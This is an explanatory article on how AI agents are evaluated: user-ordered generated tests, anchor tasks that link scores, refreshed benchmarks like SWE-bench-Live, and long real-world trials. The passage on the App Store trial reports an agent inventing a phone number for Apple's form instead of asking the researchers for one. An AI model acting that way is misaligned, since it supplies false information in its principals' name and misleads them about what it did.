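Testing in these rooms was useful because it showed that strong results elsewhere had not carried over. People scored 74% at naming objects, while the best of eight models, mostly from 2025, scored 42%. In counting objects reflected in mirrors, however, the best model scored 98% and people 83%. Most scenes had no mirror, so the right answer was often zero, and a model that always answered "zero" would have done well. One risk of this approach is that tasks drawn from one place can inherit this kind of imbalance, so a user should check how well a model would score by always giving the same answer.

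### What users gain and lose

A user-ordered test can be much more relevant than a general benchmark. The theatre learns more from a score for handling costume-hire emails than from Auto-ClawEval's average. The tasks are also new, so a model can't have memorized them, and the theatre can order more when it changes models. Rare needs become practical to test, since few people would spend two hours writing each task for a single customer. Li and colleagues add that a company could test agents on a service still in development.

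One drawback is that a seller could order only the kinds of task that its agent does well, or order many tests and publish only the best result. Suppose an agent succeeds at 60% of a kind of task and its seller orders ten tests of 20 tasks each. If the tasks are independent, the best of the ten scores will average about 76% by chance alone. Buyers can guard against this by asking the seller to commit to a request before running it and to publish every result.

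A private test also gets less scrutiny. Other people's use of SWE-bench Verified exposed faults that its original reviewers had missed, but nobody outside the theatre will look at the costume-hire tasks. The theatre's staff do know the job, though, and could read ten tasks with their grading rules in an afternoon. They could also run an agent that does nothing, and have language models look for contradictions. At the price of the BenchGuard audits described earlier, the language-model check would cost about $3.

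#### Training and testing on the same generator

Li and colleagues also propose using ClawEnvKit to train agents by generating more of the tasks an agent currently does badly on. These tasks could be good practice, though they don't report any training results. But it is risky to use the same generator for both training and testing.

In ClawEnvKit's environments, a mailbox may hold only two emails, a single message can satisfy a rule about several recipients, and repeating a failed call usually works. An agent trained on thousands of these environments could learn to rely on all three. Its score would then be too high even if every test task were new to it, because it would have learned patterns that recur across the generator's environments.

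Overlap between training and testing is already common. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) note in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that training tasks increasingly resemble benchmarks, and that Harbor, a leading evaluation platform, is also a training platform. Keeping the test tasks secret doesn't solve this problem if they closely resemble the training tasks.

Testing agents on tasks from a second source would show how much of their improvement is general. If training raises an agent's score from 50% to 80% on new tasks from the same generator, but only from 50% to 58% on human-written tasks for the same work, much of the gain is probably specific to the generator. Developers could reduce the problem by training and testing with different generators, or by reserving some services and types of grading rule for the test.

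### How to keep scores comparable

If the theatre only wants to choose between two agents, it can run both on the same tasks. This works even when the agents produce very different things. *LiveEvalBench* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) grades websites that models build from the same request. The criteria are the same for every model, but the evaluator adapts the checks to each site, for example by finding which buttons to click.

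Scores from different tests are hard to compare. An agent that scores 80% on a theatre's test may be worse than one that scores 70% on a law firm's, because the law firm's tasks may be harder.

Fixing the version of the generator removes some of the differences. The version has to include the model that writes the tasks, its instructions, the library of services and the types of grading rule. In ClawEnvKit, the library grows whenever a user confirms a new service, so two people using the same software could still have different generators. The harness, time limits and judging model also have to stay the same.

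It also helps to log the random seeds, the numbers that let a program repeat its random choices. ClawEnvKit doesn't fix the seed for its injected errors, so two agents can face different errors on the same task. A seed may not be enough to recreate the tasks, because a language model hosted by a company can change or give slightly different output. It is safer to save the finished environments, including the data and grading rules.

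These records let someone repeat a test, but they don't show whether one test is harder than another. The tests need some tasks in common to compare their difficulty.

#### A linking example

Anchor tasks are a fixed set of tasks that every user adds to their own test. Exam boards have long used shared questions to compare different editions of an exam. Two agents' results on the anchor tasks show how they differ in ability, which makes it possible to estimate how each would have done on the other's test.

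Suppose the theatre tests agent A and the law firm tests agent B. Each uses 100 tasks of its own plus 50 anchor tasks that they share. The table shows each score and its odds, the number of successes for each failure.

| | Own test | Anchor tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A (theatre) | 80%, odds of 4 | 60%, odds of 1.5 |
| Agent B (law firm) | 70%, odds of 2.33 | 75%, odds of 3 |

Agent A has the higher score on its own test, but agent B did better on the shared tasks, where its odds were 3/1.5 = 2 times as high. If the same ratio holds for the theatre's tasks, then

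B's odds on the theatre's test = 4 × 2 = 8

which is a success rate of 8/9, or 89%, compared with agent A's 80%. In the other direction, agent A's odds on the law firm's test would be 2.33/2 = 1.17, or about 54%, compared with agent B's 70%. The theatre's tasks were evidently easier, which made agent A look better than it was.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Both agents attempted the anchors under the same conditions, and neither had trained on them.
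- Agent B's advantage, measured as a ratio of odds, is the same on all three sets of tasks.
- The tasks within each set are about equally difficult, and the results are independent passes or failures.
- The tasks are possible and the grader is accurate. Otherwise, the formula could predict a score above the highest that an agent could reach.

The assumption about agent B's advantage is the most doubtful. If most of the anchors involve calendars, agent B might do better on them and still be worse at answering customers' emails. The anchors should therefore cover the same kinds of work as the tests they link. The theatre could also check the estimate by running agent B on 20 or 30 of the theatre's own tasks.

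The estimate is also imprecise. If we treat the scores as unrelated, the 95% interval for agent B's predicted score runs from about 75% to 96%. The interval for the odds ratio is 0.85 to 4.7, so 50 anchors aren't enough to be confident that agent B is better. With 200 anchors and the same percentages, the odds ratio's interval would be 1.3 to 3.1. Comparing the agents task by task on the anchors could narrow it further.

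Anchors can leak like any fixed test, and developers may be especially tempted to train on them because everyone uses them. The anchors' owners could keep them private and replace a few at a time. If a new model does much better on the old anchors than on the replacements, it was probably trained on the old ones.

### Public tests that keep changing

Refreshed public tests also provide new tasks, but everyone uses the same ones. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes SWE-bench-Live, which collects recently fixed bugs from public software projects. Its first release had 1,319 tasks from 93 projects, and its developers planned monthly updates. *SWE-MERA* (2025) describes another test that regularly adds new software problems.

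The tasks come from real work, but an automated pipeline turns them into tests. An agent sets up each project as it was when someone reported the bug, using only packages that were available at the time. The pipeline then runs the project's tests before and after the developers' fix. At least one test must change from failing to passing, and the results must be the same in repeated runs. This shows that a solution exists, but the tests can still require details that the bug report doesn't mention, as in SWE-bench Verified.

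Zhang, He and colleagues found that the OpenHands agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43.20% of SWE-bench Verified and 19.25% of SWE-bench-Live under the same settings. They suggest that agents may have become too closely adapted to SWE-bench Verified, the older benchmark.

Familiarity with the software projects in SWE-bench Verified seems to explain little of the gap, because the agent solved only 22.96% of the SWE-bench-Live tasks from those projects, compared with 18.89% of the rest. Its success rate also showed no clear trend with the age of the task, although a model is more likely to have seen older tasks in training. The remaining gap could come from memorized solutions to SWE-bench Verified. It could also arise because people screened SWE-bench Verified for unfair tasks, while software alone selected the tasks in SWE-bench-Live.

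Monthly updates alone don't make scores from different months comparable. The agent solved 48% of the tasks whose original repair changed fewer than five lines in one file, but less than 10% of those whose repair changed at least three files or more than 100 lines. Every agent would therefore score lower in a month with more large repairs. Anchor tasks, which are repeated across months, would let developers adjust for this.

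Test conditions also have to stay the same across models. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes a refreshed test in which one team runs every model five times on the full benchmark, with the same simple harness and prompts. This makes the ranking much fairer than one compiled from scores that companies obtained with their own methods, although it covers only one harness.

### A few long trials in the real world

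Tests that software can generate and grade by the thousand leave out work that takes days or whose quality is hard to judge. Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* argues that such work should be tested rigorously and regularly. Kapoor and colleagues propose "open-world evaluations," in which researchers give an agent one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and researchers study the record of the run instead of relying on one score.

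In their first trial, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. The researchers were mainly interested in the steps that coding tests leave out, such as preparing a privacy policy, completing Apple's forms and waiting for a review. They used Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, one of the harnesses from the Auto-ClawEval experiments.

The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times. Four interventions were due to Apple's rules or technical failures. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it had lost track of login details the researchers had given it. Building and submitting the app cost about $25, while repeatedly checking on Apple's review cost about $975.

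A grader that checked only whether the app was published would have recorded a success. The researchers read the logs and found that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. They had told the agent that they would count avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged this. The finished app also had a sound switch that did nothing. Problems like these could matter to someone deciding whether to let an agent act in their name, and people writing a grading rule may not think to look for them.

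Nobody could have told from Opus 4.6's score on Auto-ClawEval whether it could publish an app. But one successful trial is weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed again. The Wilson interval for one success in one attempt runs from 21% to 100%. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such trials can't cleanly rank models, because runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of different agents. The trials are also hard to repeat, because websites change and future agents may find descriptions of earlier attempts online.

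The App Store trial was the first experiment in the CRUX project. According to Princeton University, the project has completed several experiments and plans a new one every one or two months, on subjects that include AI research and governance. This schedule is frequent enough to give early warning of new abilities, but it produces far too few trials to estimate how reliable an agent is.

### Which test suits which decision?

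Li and colleagues see ClawEnvKit as a test to run before deploying an agent, in addition to later monitoring, user feedback and studies by people. The best test depends on the decision it is meant to inform.

| Decision | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| Which of two agents should do a particular job? | A user-ordered test with the same tasks for both agents, after someone who knows the job has read the grading rules |
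| Has an update made an agent worse? | Saved environments from an earlier test, run again under the same conditions |
| Will an agent cope when its tools change? | The same tasks before and after a controlled change |
| Which model is best at a common kind of work? | A refreshed public test that one group runs in several harnesses |
| Should companies or governments prepare for a new ability? | A few long real-world trials, with detailed records that other people can examine |
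| Can an agent work without supervision? | Repeated tests of the job, followed by a supervised trial on real work in which people record every serious mistake |
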